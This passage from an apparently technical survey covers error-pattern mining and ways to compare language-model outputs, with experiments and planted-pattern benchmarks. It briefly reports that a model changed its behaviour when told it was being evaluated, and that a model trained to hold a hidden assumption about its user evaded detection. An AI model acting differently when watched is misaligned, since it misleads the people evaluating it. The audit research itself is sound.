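These scores show that counting is still unusually hard for models, but they don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the selection favored questions that models get wrong. In one picture, 106 rings have the same color, and GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. The tests in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), several of which involve counting, were harder still for models. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while people averaged 96.1%.

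Models still guess from context. Four models read the made-up word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout". This resembles answering "photographer" without looking at the photo, although a few examples can't show how common such guessing is.

The words "how many" probably predict errors less well than they used to. If a model can count four mugs but not 106 rings, it fails because of the picture, and the two questions may contain nearly the same words. A pattern miner could still find the problem if a developer added facts about the picture to each question, such as the number of objects in it.

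### Names in a new corpus

The third model labels the names of people, places and organizations. Its F-score was 0.93 on CoNLL03, the dataset used to train it. On OntoNotes, which covers a wider range of topics, the score fell to 0.61.

Several of the 190 patterns that Premise found in the errors exposed differences between the two datasets.

| Pattern | Difference in OntoNotes | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
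| (-LRB-)(-RRB-) | codes in place of round brackets | convert the codes before running the model |
| ('s), (Wall)(Street) | different rules for labeling names | use the same rules for both datasets |
| God, Jesus, Samuel | Bible excerpts in which nobody labeled the names | label the excerpts or leave them out |

None of these patterns shows that the model is bad at recognizing names. If it labels "Jesus" as a person in an unlabeled Bible excerpt, this counts as an error, even though most people would agree with the label. The drop to 0.61 therefore exaggerates how much worse the model became, though it isn't clear by how much.

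The Bible excerpts also show why a list of error patterns can be more useful here than a list of anchors. "Jesus" may well be an anchor for the label "person", which would correctly explain the model's prediction, but the prediction isn't the problem. A developer would have to notice that many of the supposed errors come from the same kind of text, which is easier with Premise's 190 patterns than with the 4,100 from Anchors.

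### Retraining on sentences that match the patterns

Hedderich and colleagues then tested whether the patterns could help improve the model. For each of the 50 patterns that saved the most bits, they randomly drew five sentences containing it from the OntoNotes training data. Two patterns had no matches there, which left 240 sentences. They fine-tuned the model on these for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. They repeated the sampling and fine-tuning 20 times with different random seeds.

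The average F-score rose from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for sentences chosen completely at random. The standard errors were 0.003 and 0.005, so the difference of 0.05 is more than eight times its standard error and very unlikely to be luck. The gain is good for only 240 sentences, but it recovers just a fifth of the drop from 0.93 to 0.61.

The test shows that the patterns helped select useful training sentences, but not that they correctly identified the causes of the errors, because random sentences are a weak comparison. Many random sentences contain no names, so they teach the model little about labeling them. Sentences that match a pattern are also likely to be longer, since longer sentences have more chances to match, and they tend to contain more names. A better control would use random sentences that the model gets wrong, with about the same length and number of names. A second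 control, using sentences chosen with a simple list of error-prone words, would show whether Premise's more complex patterns add anything.

The gain might also be smaller on new texts. Premise mined the OntoNotes development set, and the paper doesn't name a separate test set for the retrained models. If the researchers tested those models on the development set again, they had chosen the patterns already knowing which errors needed fixing.

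Fine-tuning could even have raised the model's score on OntoNotes while making it worse at finding names. If the 240 sentences included Bible excerpts, the model would have learned to leave "Jesus" unlabeled. Reporting the change in errors for each pattern, along with the new score on CoNLL03, would have shown whether this happened.

### When the gold label is wrong

Labeling problems also affect much simpler tasks. *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) studied reviews that five classifiers using BERT's text representations all got wrong. The researchers sampled 60 of these reviews from each of three datasets, and four people examined each one to decide whether the model or the gold label was wrong.

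Wrong gold labels were blamed for 33% of the sampled errors on Amazon product reviews, and for 16.7% and 6.7% on two sets of film reviews. The share of wrong labels among all the Amazon reviews could be much lower, because the sample contained only errors, and a good classifier's errors include nearly all of the wrong labels.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews have the wrong label and a classifier predicts the true sentiment 95% of the time. It makes 49 real errors on the 980 correctly labeled reviews. It also disagrees with 19 of the 20 wrong labels, so 19 of its 68 apparent errors (28%) are labeling mistakes. If the classifier improves to 99%, it has only about 30 apparent errors, and two thirds of them are labeling mistakes. Error analysis therefore needs cleaner labels as models get better.

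Random labeling mistakes are unlikely to produce a pattern because the mislabeled texts have no particular words in common, but systematic mistakes can produce a very strong one, as the Bible excerpts did. Retraining a model on systematically mislabeled texts teaches it to repeat the mistakes.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the label is wrong. The Amazon labels came from star ratings, and one review labeled positive says a rope "completely broke off" after a couple of months. The buyer may still have given it four stars, so the label may be right if the task is to predict the rating, even though it is wrong as a judgment of what the text says.

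Other reviews were hard for people too. Many product reviews mixed praise and criticism, as in "Expensive but won't oxidize metal", and many film reviews were sarcastic. In 25% to 37% of the sampled errors, depending on the dataset, the people who examined them agreed that the text contained enough clues for a correct prediction. These errors are the most likely to respond to better training, though their causes varied. Comparisons and contrasts were common problems in product reviews, while some film reviews required knowledge of directors or earlier films.

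### Analysts who define their own error groups

Instead of mining patterns, researchers often read some errors and sort them by hand. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers that did this. Each paper examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The categories were also vague. When several experts tried to recreate a group of errors from the same published description, their versions ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

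Errudite makes analysts define groups of examples as precise queries, such as questions with more than 20 words. It then finds every match, including the ones the model got right. The paper uses the tool to test a popular theory about BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage. The theory is that BiDAF names a person when a question calls for one, but often picks the wrong person from the passage.

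Other entities of the same type as the correct answer apparently didn't make questions much harder for BiDAF. When the correct answer was an entity, such as a person or a date, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 79% when the passage also contained other entities of that type. The errors alone had seemed to support the theory that such entities were a problem, because in 192 cases, or 5.7% of all errors, the model had picked a wrong answer of the right type.

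Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol and ran the model again. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 29%. In the other 23%, it chose the same place in the text, where only the symbol remained. The wrong entity therefore contributed to about half of these errors. But removing any wrong answer gives the correct one a better chance, so a control should also replace wrong answers of other types.

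Errudite can only test ideas that somebody has already had. *iSEA* (2022) helps by automatically generating rules that describe groups of texts with many errors. Users can then inspect the groups, define their own and test possible causes. The evidence for iSEA comes from two worked examples and interviews with experts, and the paper leaves a formal user study to future work.

### Language models that name the errors

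Newer systems have a language model read the wrong answers and explain them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applied this to about 7,000 failures from 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a language model receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer and any correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, looks for the first major mistake and gives it a short name. It then groups these names into broader categories.

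Of the 17 resulting categories, the most common, at 15.6% of failures, was leaving out something the question asked for. In one example, a model had to find all positive integers whose cubes add up to 2001. It found the right numbers but gave only one of the three possible orders as its final answer. A word miner would probably miss this kind of error, because it depends on the answer and not on any particular word in the question.

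The categories don't tell a developer which new questions are risky, because nobody can search for questions that a model will answer incompletely. The system also processes only failures, so it can't calculate an error rate. Wu and colleagues' BiDAF example shows how misleading it can be to examine failures alone.

It is unclear how accurate the explanations are. A second language model accepted 91% of them. But when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of error names by hand, 25 pairs referred to different errors. Both results could be right, since an answer may contain several mistakes. The second model may also accept explanations that are plausible but wrong.

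The broad categories seem more stable than the individual names. With a larger sample and reworded instructions, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller sample and a different model, only 52% did, although most of the common ones survived. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar check, in which critiques from two models fell into an existing set of categories in similar proportions ("confusion" accounted for 47.2% of one model's critiques and 44.2% of the other's). This is reassuring, but the check assigned every critique to its nearest category, even if none fit well, and two language models may miss the same problems.

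People can correct some of these problems. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a language model explains errors at specific points in an AI agent's work and merges the explanations into categories. People then adjust the boundaries between the categories. Each error gets one main cause, which makes the results easy to count but hides cases where an error had several causes.

Developers can also act on these categories without retraining the model. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) turns each category into written advice with right and wrong examples, then adds it to the model's prompt. Testing the prompt with and without this advice would show whether it helps. To tell whether the categories themselves matter, a developer would also need to test advice based on the same number of randomly chosen failures.

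## Patterns that separate the outputs of two prompts or two language models

Pattern mining can show how outputs change when a developer rewrites a prompt or switches to a newer model. The developer generates many texts before and after the change, and a pattern miner finds words that are more common in one batch than in the other. The two batches take the place of the wrong and right answers used in error analysis, so the method also works for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a short story about a doctor.

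The batches have to be large because language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt rarely produces the same text twice. Suppose a phrase occurs in 12% of one model's answers and 3% of another's. With ten answers from each, it would appear in about one of the first model's answers and probably none of the second's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 answers from each, it would appear in about 60 and 15, and a gap that large almost never occurs by chance.

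Some tests show only whether two models' answers differ overall, but a developer usually also wants to know how they differ. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) used such a test to compare several models with GPT-4 and found significant differences for only two at the sample size it used.

### Spotlight

Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, present an approach called Spotlight. It takes two sets of generated texts, G₁ and G₂, which come either from two prompts or from two models given the same prompt. A pattern p is an itemset of tokens, so their order doesn't matter, and it occurs in a text g if

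p ⊆ set(g)

The goal is to find the patterns that occur in systematically more texts of one set than of the other.

In most experiments, the researchers generated 500 texts per set. They tried several mining methods on texts with planted differences and chose Premise. They ran it with G₁ and G₂ in place of the wrong and right answers, and without its groups of alternative words. Running it took seconds or minutes on a laptop. A person then reads the patterns and some of the matching texts, and decides what the difference is and whether it matters.

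Comparing the outputs of two prompts or models has an advantage over searching for error patterns, because the developer chooses what differs between them. If two prompts differ only in a name, a difference in their outputs too large to be chance must come from the name. To estimate how many patterns arise by chance, the developer can run the miner on two batches of outputs from the same prompt, where every pattern it finds is a false alarm.

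### Separators and personas

In one experiment, Hedderich and colleagues took 500 statements from an existing set of opinion questions and asked Llama 2 whether each was true or false. They removed the original instruction to answer with a single word and tried three ways of laying out the prompt.

| Layout of the prompt | Agrees | Disagrees | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| line breaks | 201 | 296 | 3 |
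| double bars in place of line breaks | 28 | 462 | 10 |
| line breaks and extra spaces | 273 | 219 | 8 |

With double bars, the model disagreed with 92% of the statements, although the questions were the same. The patterns also showed changes in style. About 23% of the double-bar answers copied the bars. Among answers to prompts with extra spaces, 12% contained "However" and "note", usually to introduce a counterargument, compared with 3% for prompts with plain line breaks.

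The token counts can be misleading if nobody reads the texts. With extra spaces, the model disagreed 219 times, but only 89 answers contained the token "False", so counting that token alone would have put disagreement at 18% instead of 44%. Many of the other disagreeing answers probably expressed disagreement in a sentence, since "I" and "think" also became more common.

The researchers also added personas to three of the questions, such as a conservative person who values tradition, and generated 500 answers for each combination. Most patterns were unsurprising, such as "traditional" and "roles" appearing often in the conservative persona's answers about gender. But the pattern {You, you, believe} revealed a failure in 41 answers by an "agreeable" persona, where the model told the reader what the reader believed instead of giving its own answer. Someone who read ten of the 500 answers at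 random would have had about a 42% chance of seeing none of the 41.

### Doctors, farmers and a change of model

In another experiment, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote 500 stories each about a day in the life of a doctor. The prompt either gave no name or called the doctor Dr. Smith or Dr. Li. The table shows how many of the doctors were male and female. In eight stories per model, the gender of the unnamed doctor was unclear.

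| Doctor in the prompt | Llama 2 (male / female) | Llama 3.1 (male / female) |
|---|---|---|
| no name | 132 / 360 | 70 / 422 |
| Dr. Smith | 499 / 1 | 344 / 156 |
| Dr. Li | 280 / 220 | 107 / 393 |

Without a name, 73% of Llama 2's doctors were female. With the name Smith, more than 99% were male. The name Li also raised the male share, from 27% to 56%, so part of the effect may come from naming the doctor at all. Testing more surnames would show how much is specific to Smith. For Dr. Li, the newer model raised the share of women from 44% to 79%. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 56%, but according to its own table that is the share of men.)

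Premise found the shift through the patterns {He, he} and {She, she}, which require both the capitalized and lowercase forms. These patterns are only clues to the doctor's gender. Nineteen of the Smith stories contained both "She" and "she", but only one had a female doctor, presumably because the others mentioned female patients or colleagues. The researchers therefore counted the doctors separately.

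The name affected much more than gender. "General" and "practitioner" appeared together in 239 of the Smith stories, up from 49 without a name, and "small" and "town" in 167, up from 33. "Brilliant" appeared in 180 of the Li stories, up from 7. A developer who had decided in advance to measure only gender would have missed these changes.

Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o mini changed the stories in ways that would be hard to predict.

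| Story | Pattern | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Li | breakfast, oatmeal | 0 | 305 |
| Dr. Li | positive, impact | 388 | 0 |
| farmer from Kenya | Juma | 16 | 310 |
| farmer from Kenya | Mwai, Mwai's | 25 | 0 |
| farmer from Kenya | Wanjiku, Wanjiku's | 13 | 0 |

The older model gave its Kenyan farmers a variety of names, some of which occurred only once in 500 stories. The newer model called most of them Juma. A name that occurs once is far too rare to become a pattern, so the miner mainly shows "Juma", and a person has to look up the names it replaced.

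People disagree on how to judge variety in generated text. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026) asked whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Token patterns would pick up the names but probably not the plots.

GPT-4o mini also wrote stories about farmers from Kansas and Kenya. "Golden" and "wheat" appeared together in 151 Kansas stories and no Kenyan ones, while "family" appeared in 50 Kenyan stories and only 3 from Kansas. The prompt misspelled the country as "Kenia". Since a few extra spaces changed the opinions Llama 2 expressed, it would be worth checking whether the misspelling affected the stories.

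### Whether patterns help people

Hedderich and colleagues recruited 50 people on the crowdworking site Prolific and analyzed the answers of 47. Most had little technical background. Each person did two tasks, each time comparing two groups of ten texts of about 30 words and describing any general differences. One task used descriptions of Dr. Smith and Dr. Li, which differed in gender, and the other used descriptions of a harvest, which differed in the crops. Each person saw a token pattern for one of the tasks.

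Without a pattern, fewer than 60% of people found the gender difference for the doctors, and only 25% found the crop difference for the harvests. Success rates were significantly higher with a pattern, especially for the crops (p < 0.05 for gender and p < 0.01 for crops). A pattern also cut the average time from 208 to 171 seconds for the doctors and from 301 to 207 for the harvests. People also found the tasks easier with a pattern, though the improvements in effort and confidence weren't statistically significant.

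Patterns did less to stop people from seeing differences that weren't there. The harvest texts differed systematically only in their crops, but 54% of people without the pattern and 43% of people with it reported other differences, such as farm size or the use of machinery.

The test was also easier than real use. The pattern for the harvests was "maize, beans", which nearly states the answer, and the researchers showed people only the pattern for the difference they had to find. A developer would get a list and have to decide which entries matter. The study supports the claim that people can use a relevant pattern, but it doesn't show that they can pick one out of 50. It also didn't test whether a plain sentence, such as "the second group grows different crops", would have helped even more.

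### Describing the difference in a sentence

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used GPT-3 to write sentences describing how two groups of texts differ. Given five texts from each group, GPT-3 completed a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts produced 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is more positive".

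Ten texts are too few to represent a corpus, and GPT-3 sometimes based a description on just one of them or produced an unrelated one. A second language model, the verifier, therefore checked each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group. The score is the share of pairs in which the description fits the text from the correct group better, so a description that doesn't distinguish the groups scores about 50%.

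The researchers tested the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described how the two classes differ. They counted a dataset as a success if at least one of the system's top five sentences came close to a human description. A smaller version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the datasets by itself, 31% with the verifier, and 61% with both the verifier and additional training. The largest version reached 76%. Adding the verifier alone raised the number of successes from 4 to 17, so a good description was probably already among the candidates for about a quarter of the 50 initial failures.

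A true description can still be useless. If one group contains essays with high scores, "achieves higher scores" is true by definition but explains nothing about the writing. In a later system, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal, such as comparing writing styles. This made relevant proposals 31% more common. They measure how valid a description h is by

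V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over group A) − (average of T(h, x) over group B)

where T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. A language model estimates T during the search. For a token pattern, T is always exactly 0 or 1 and needs no judge. "Juma", for example, has a V of 310/500 − 16/500, or 0.59.

The researchers collected 675 pairs of corpora for testing such systems, including pairs of outputs from two language models and pairs that contrast the inputs a model got right with those it got wrong. They warn that their system finds correlations, which may not be causes.

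### HypotheSAEs

Having a language model judge every candidate on every text takes many model calls. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, which searches numerical features instead and writes descriptions only for the best ones. It converts each text into an embedding, which a sparse autoencoder then represents with a few active features. A regression selects the features that best predict a target, such as a speaker's party. The target could also be which of two models wrote the text. Finally, GPT-4o reads texts that activate a selected feature strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference.

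The sentence may not match the feature perfectly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let S(Z) be the gap in the average target between texts with and without feature Z, and S(Ẑ) the same gap for texts that do and don't fit the sentence. If the target lies between 0 and 1, then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision and recall measure how well the sentence and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose 70% of speeches with a feature are Republican, compared with 40% of those without it, a gap of 0.30. If precision and recall are both at least 0.9, and the feature and the sentence each apply to a tenth of the speeches, the gap can shrink by at most δ = 0.11, so the sentence keeps a gap of at least 0.19. If one of them is only 0.7, δ is 0.33, which is larger than the original gap, so no gap is guaranteed,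 although the sentence may still separate the parties.

On news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the method's 60 sentences remained significant on new texts, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. Running the method on the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. The two methods that relied most on language models cost $11 and $70 and took roughly 10 and 15 hours, even though they used fewer speeches.

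An earlier analysis of the speeches had listed 300 n-grams (two- and three-word phrases) typical of one party. A classifier that used only these phrases had an AUC of 0.61, meaning that it ranked a random Republican speech as more Republican than a random Democratic one 61% of the time. Adding 33 HypotheSAEs sentences raised the AUC to 0.74. Democrats used one of the phrases, "oil companies", more often, but the phrase doesn't show what they thought of the companies. The corresponding sentence was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

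This shows that the sentences add information, though a newer miner might also have found better phrases. In a shorter list of 20 sentences for the same speeches, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was that the speech "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'", which a text search can count exactly without a language model.

Researchers have since adapted the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets the regression account for other known variables, which would help if two batches of texts also differed in topic. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find cues that distinguish AI-written from human text. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a related tool that connects sparse autoencoder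 features to a classifier's predictions and errors.

### Comparing recent language models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features to compare models' answers. They ran every model's answers through Llama 3.3 and recorded which of the autoencoder's 65,536 features were active in each answer. They then looked for features that were active in more of one model's answers than another's.

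Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models of the time. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked about a basket, it pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, structured thinking became 19 percentage points more common in its answers to coding problems. Their method found larger differences than language models did when comparing the answers directly, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost.

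That advantage may depend on how well the competing method is built. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model approach and found that it did about as well as the autoencoder method, though their descriptions differed in style. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model wrote that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method described more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up such tables, and Spotlight would probably have found the pipes as well.

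A fluent sentence may also be wrong. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) test each sentence on new prompts. A language model sees the sentence and one answer, without knowing which model wrote the answer, and scores how well it fits the sentence's description of each model. The researchers then apply a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted sentences to 5%.

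On one set of prompts, an average of 108 out of 135 sentences passed when the second model had undergone a major change, retraining on another model's reasoning. When the researchers had only edited some of its knowledge, 41 passed. The other 94 may have been false or just too subtle to confirm, but without the test, a developer could not have told them apart from the 41 that passed. Those 41 were also weak, with an average AUC of 0.63.

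### Words or sentences

A search for "Juma" gives the same count every time and finds the stories that contain the word. The number of answers judged "sarcastic" may change if a different language model does the judging or its instruction is reworded.

But a list of tokens can make a simple difference, such as a change in length, hard to see. Kempf and colleagues studied a model whose average answer fell from 496 tokens to 68 after retraining. Nearly every common word would be missing from many of the short answers, so Spotlight would probably return a long list of ordinary words. The language-model method correctly reported that the answers had become shorter, which the autoencoder method missed.

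*BehaviorBox* groups words by their context and finds groups that one model predicts better than another does, such as "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements. These groups are more specific than single tokens but still identify particular words in the text.

Developers can also use sentences to find a difference and a simple program to measure it. Kempf and colleagues searched the Gemini answers with a regular expression and found that the share containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model had estimated that the difference appeared 11.4% of the time, which is reasonably close. This works only for differences a program can recognize, so someone still has to read a sample to measure a change in tone.

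Jiang and colleagues studied the training data of Tülu 3, a language model, and found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers. They read the examples and found the exact phrase, "I hope it is correct". They then tested the model with new prompts and found that it had learned to add this phrase to its answers, especially for problems with several parts and a character, and sometimes even for programming questions. Mining the answers could have found the phrase, but probably not the kind of question that triggers it, because such questions need not share any words.

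Comparing outputs can reveal only the differences that appear in them. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model that had learned in training to assume its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, because the model never expressed it in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Few of the prompts were suited to eliciting it, and even suitable prompts did so rarely and inconsistently.

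## Tests with patterns planted in the data

There is no complete list of the patterns a miner should find for a real model, so researchers can't count the ones it misses. Premise returned 55 patterns for Visual7W, and a reader can judge whether those make sense, but nobody knows how many others it missed. Researchers therefore insert their own patterns into the data and check how many the miner returns.

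Researchers can plant patterns in the texts the miner will search, for example by adding "how many" mostly to texts labeled "wrong". This requires no model, so any miss is a failure of the miner. They can also plant a phrase in training data, train a model on it, and see whether a miner identifies the phrase as a shortcut. This is closer to real use, but a miss is harder to interpret because the model may never have learned the phrase. The artificial sepsis documents had a similar problem, since a network could predict the labels without using every term that determined them.

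### Strict and soft scores

The usual score is F1, the F-score for a list of patterns. Its strict version counts a pattern as found only if the miner returns exactly the right words:

F1 = matches / ( matches + ½ × (missed patterns + wrong patterns) )

Many miners return only fragments of longer patterns and so score close to zero. In the Premise study, Hedderich and colleagues therefore also use a soft version, which gives partial credit:

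soft recall = average over planted patterns p of the largest |p ∩ q| / |p| for any returned pattern q

soft precision = average over returned patterns q of the largest |p ∩ q| / |p| for any planted pattern p

(The published formulas show sums, but the scores stay between 0 and 1 only if the formulas use averages instead.) The Spotlight study uses a looser test, accepting any returned pattern that shares at least one word with a planted one. The table shows the credit for four possible answers when the planted pattern is "I hope this email finds you well".

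| Returned pattern | Strict | Soft (Premise) | Soft (Spotlight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all seven words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hope, email, finds, well | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| you | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| all seven words and "professor" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A soft score in one study therefore can't be compared with a soft score in the other. Neither soft version penalizes extra words.

### Premise on artificial data

Hedderich and colleagues first tested Premise on tables with 10,000 rows, which stand for texts, and 1,000 columns, which stand for words. Half of the rows had one label and half had the other. The researchers drew patterns of two to five words until the patterns covered half of the vocabulary, which takes well over 100 patterns. They put each pattern into about 150 rows, 90% of them with the same label. Each pattern word also occurred in about 50 random rows, and each remaining word in about 150. To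 add noise, they flipped 0.1% of all entries.

Most of the older methods got worse once the vocabulary reached several hundred words, and when one label became much rarer than the other. Both results matter for error analysis, where vocabularies are large and errors are usually the rarer label. C-SALT, which breaks a table down into recurring sets of words, was fairly precise when the labels were balanced but found almost none of the patterns. Subgroup discovery and Cortana handled a weaker link between patterns and labels better, but their soft F1 stayed below 0.4 and 0.6 respectively in most cases, while Premise scored close to 1.

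The rivals even had some help. Subgroup discovery received the true number of patterns and their maximum length, which a developer wouldn't know.

In the hardest version of the test, only 60% of a pattern's rows had the same label. A pattern in 150 rows would occur 90 times with one label and 60 times with the other, which only just passes Premise's filter (Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.009, and the limit is 0.01). Premise would miss much weaker links at this size.

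However, the tables don't test one of Premise's known weaknesses, which is that it skips pairs of words whose texts barely overlap. In these tables, two words from the same planted pattern usually share more than half of their rows.

For a more realistic test, the researchers planted 12 patterns in about 3,400 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. These sentences had about 6,000 distinct words, and each pattern went into about 150 of them. The researchers then added noise by labeling some sentences that contained a pattern as correct and some that contained none as errors. Premise kept a strict F1 above 0.92 throughout. GRAB, which mines small sets of rules, also withstood the noise but did worse on long patterns. Decision trees failed even at moderate noise levels, and SPuManTE returned thousands of redundant patterns.

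Without Fisher's test, Premise's score fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. This supports the earlier suspicion that description length alone isn't a strict enough filter.

Premise also found patterns containing groups of alternative words, with an F1 close to 0.9. But the researchers gave the words in each group artificial embeddings that lay close together, so the test gave Premise better information than real embeddings provide. They also chose pattern words that never occurred together in the original sentences. This practically rules out common words such as "how" and "many" and makes planted combinations unusually easy to detect.

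### Pronouns in stories about doctors

The Spotlight benchmarks contain planted differences between two groups of generated texts. Hedderich and colleagues generated all the texts with the same kind of prompt, split them in half and changed words by fixed rules, so any systematic difference between the halves comes from those rules.

The first benchmark uses stories about a male doctor. The researchers changed the pronouns so that 50% of the doctors were male in one group and 60% to 90% were male in the other. A method succeeded if it listed any gendered pronoun. The table shows the results when 80% of the doctors in the second group were male. C-tf-idf ranks single words by how typical they are of one group.

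| Method | 10 texts per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | missed | found | found | found | found |
| PySubgroup (subgroup discovery) | missed | found | found | found | found |
| c-tf-idf | found | found | found | found | found |
| Cortana | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| GPT-4o, full texts | found | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, first two sentences | found | found | found | missed | missed |
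| Llama 3.1 70B, first two sentences | missed | found | found | found | missed |

Finding the difference with ten texts per group is less impressive than it looks, because eight male doctors against five is weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time, so Premise was arguably right to report nothing. With 100 texts per group, Premise missed only the smallest difference, 60% against 50%, which Fisher's test would need nearly 300 texts per group to detect.

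C-tf-idf's perfect record is less convincing than it looks. The researchers chose how many words it would list, and a list needed only one pronoun to count as a success. Pronouns are very common in stories, so c-tf-idf might list them even if the groups didn't differ. Running every method on two groups with the same share of male doctors would show how often this happens.

The dashes for GPT-4o are there because the researchers hit a limit on how much text they could send per minute. Llama 3.1 ran into memory and input limits. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The drop at 150 and 200 texts is more interesting, because more texts give stronger evidence of a difference, and a method that counts words should do better.

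### Phrases and rare words

The second benchmark uses polite emails to a professor. In half of them, the researchers made the language more casual with rules such as replacing "Dear Professor" with "Hey" or "please" with "plz". They applied each matching rule with a probability of 0.3. This gave 32 to 35 patterns of up to ten tokens for each of ten prompts.

Premise had a strict F1 of 0.37, while c-tf-idf, PySubgroup and Cortana all scored 0. C-tf-idf can't return phrases, and the researchers limited PySubgroup's patterns to four words because longer ones would have taken more than ten hours per prompt. Still, some of the planted patterns were single words, which all three could have found.

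With the soft score, Premise had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7. Many of its patterns were fragments, such as "hope, email, finds, well". It also returned "plz" and "wanna" as one pattern, although two separate rules had inserted them. A person would still learn from either result that the emails had become less formal.

Another of its patterns, "forward, hearing, from, look", doesn't match any of the published rules. It may be one of the false alarms that fixed phrases tend to cause.

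Premise's misses are also partly predictable. There were five casual greetings to choose from, so "Hey" would occur in at most about 15 of the 250 altered emails. If it occurred nowhere else, it would save about 15 bits, but stating a one-word pattern takes roughly 27 bits.

The third benchmark tests this weakness directly. Hedderich and colleagues generated 10,000 positive film reviews and replaced the positive adjectives and adverbs in half of them with their opposites. This created 1,106 single-word patterns with very different frequencies. Every method except Cortana found the most frequent patterns, but only PySubgroup reliably found those of medium frequency.

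In this test, even a word that appears only in the altered reviews must occur more than 30 times before Premise lists it, whereas Fisher's test alone would accept it after seven. The stricter requirement keeps Premise's lists short, but a developer looking for rare words should probably use a different miner. The comparison also somewhat favors PySubgroup, because it measures recall, which doesn't penalize wrong entries, and because the researchers had told PySubgroup that every pattern was one word long.

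### Newer tests with language models

Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts combined things that rarely go together, such as Croatian and many emojis, or baseball rules and slang. The sparse autoencoder method recovered these combinations by looking for pairs of features with a high NPMI but unrelated descriptions. A person would still have to pick out the interesting pairs from a longer list.

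A language model that read all 1,000 texts found the combinations only some of the time. Its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even with most of the randomness in its output removed, whereas counting would give the same result in any order. The study mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than GPT-4o but no longer current, so longer inputs alone evidently didn't solve the problem.

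The researchers also compared groups of texts with known differences, either in film genre or in tone. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched each known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some features were only indirect clues, such as question-and-answer transitions in educational content for an "organized" tone.

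### Decoys in DISCO's training data

Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO, the method that mines frequent phrases and inserts them into neutral contexts, by planting phrases they call decoys in training data. In MultiRC, "one two three four" accompanied true answers and "ten nine eight seven" accompanied false ones. Some decoys for film reviews were random words, such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" for positive reviews.

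The researchers put a decoy in 20% or 80% of the texts (the contamination rate) and paired it with its usual label 60% or 90% of the time (the bias). A decoy counted as detected if DISCO's final list linked the phrase to the right label. With both settings high, DISCO found the decoys on every dataset except SST-2. Raising the bias helped more than raising the contamination rate.

That fits how NPMI works. Suppose two opposite decoys each appear in half of the contaminated texts, and the model's predictions match the training labels.

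| Contamination rate | Bias | NPMI of each decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.58 |

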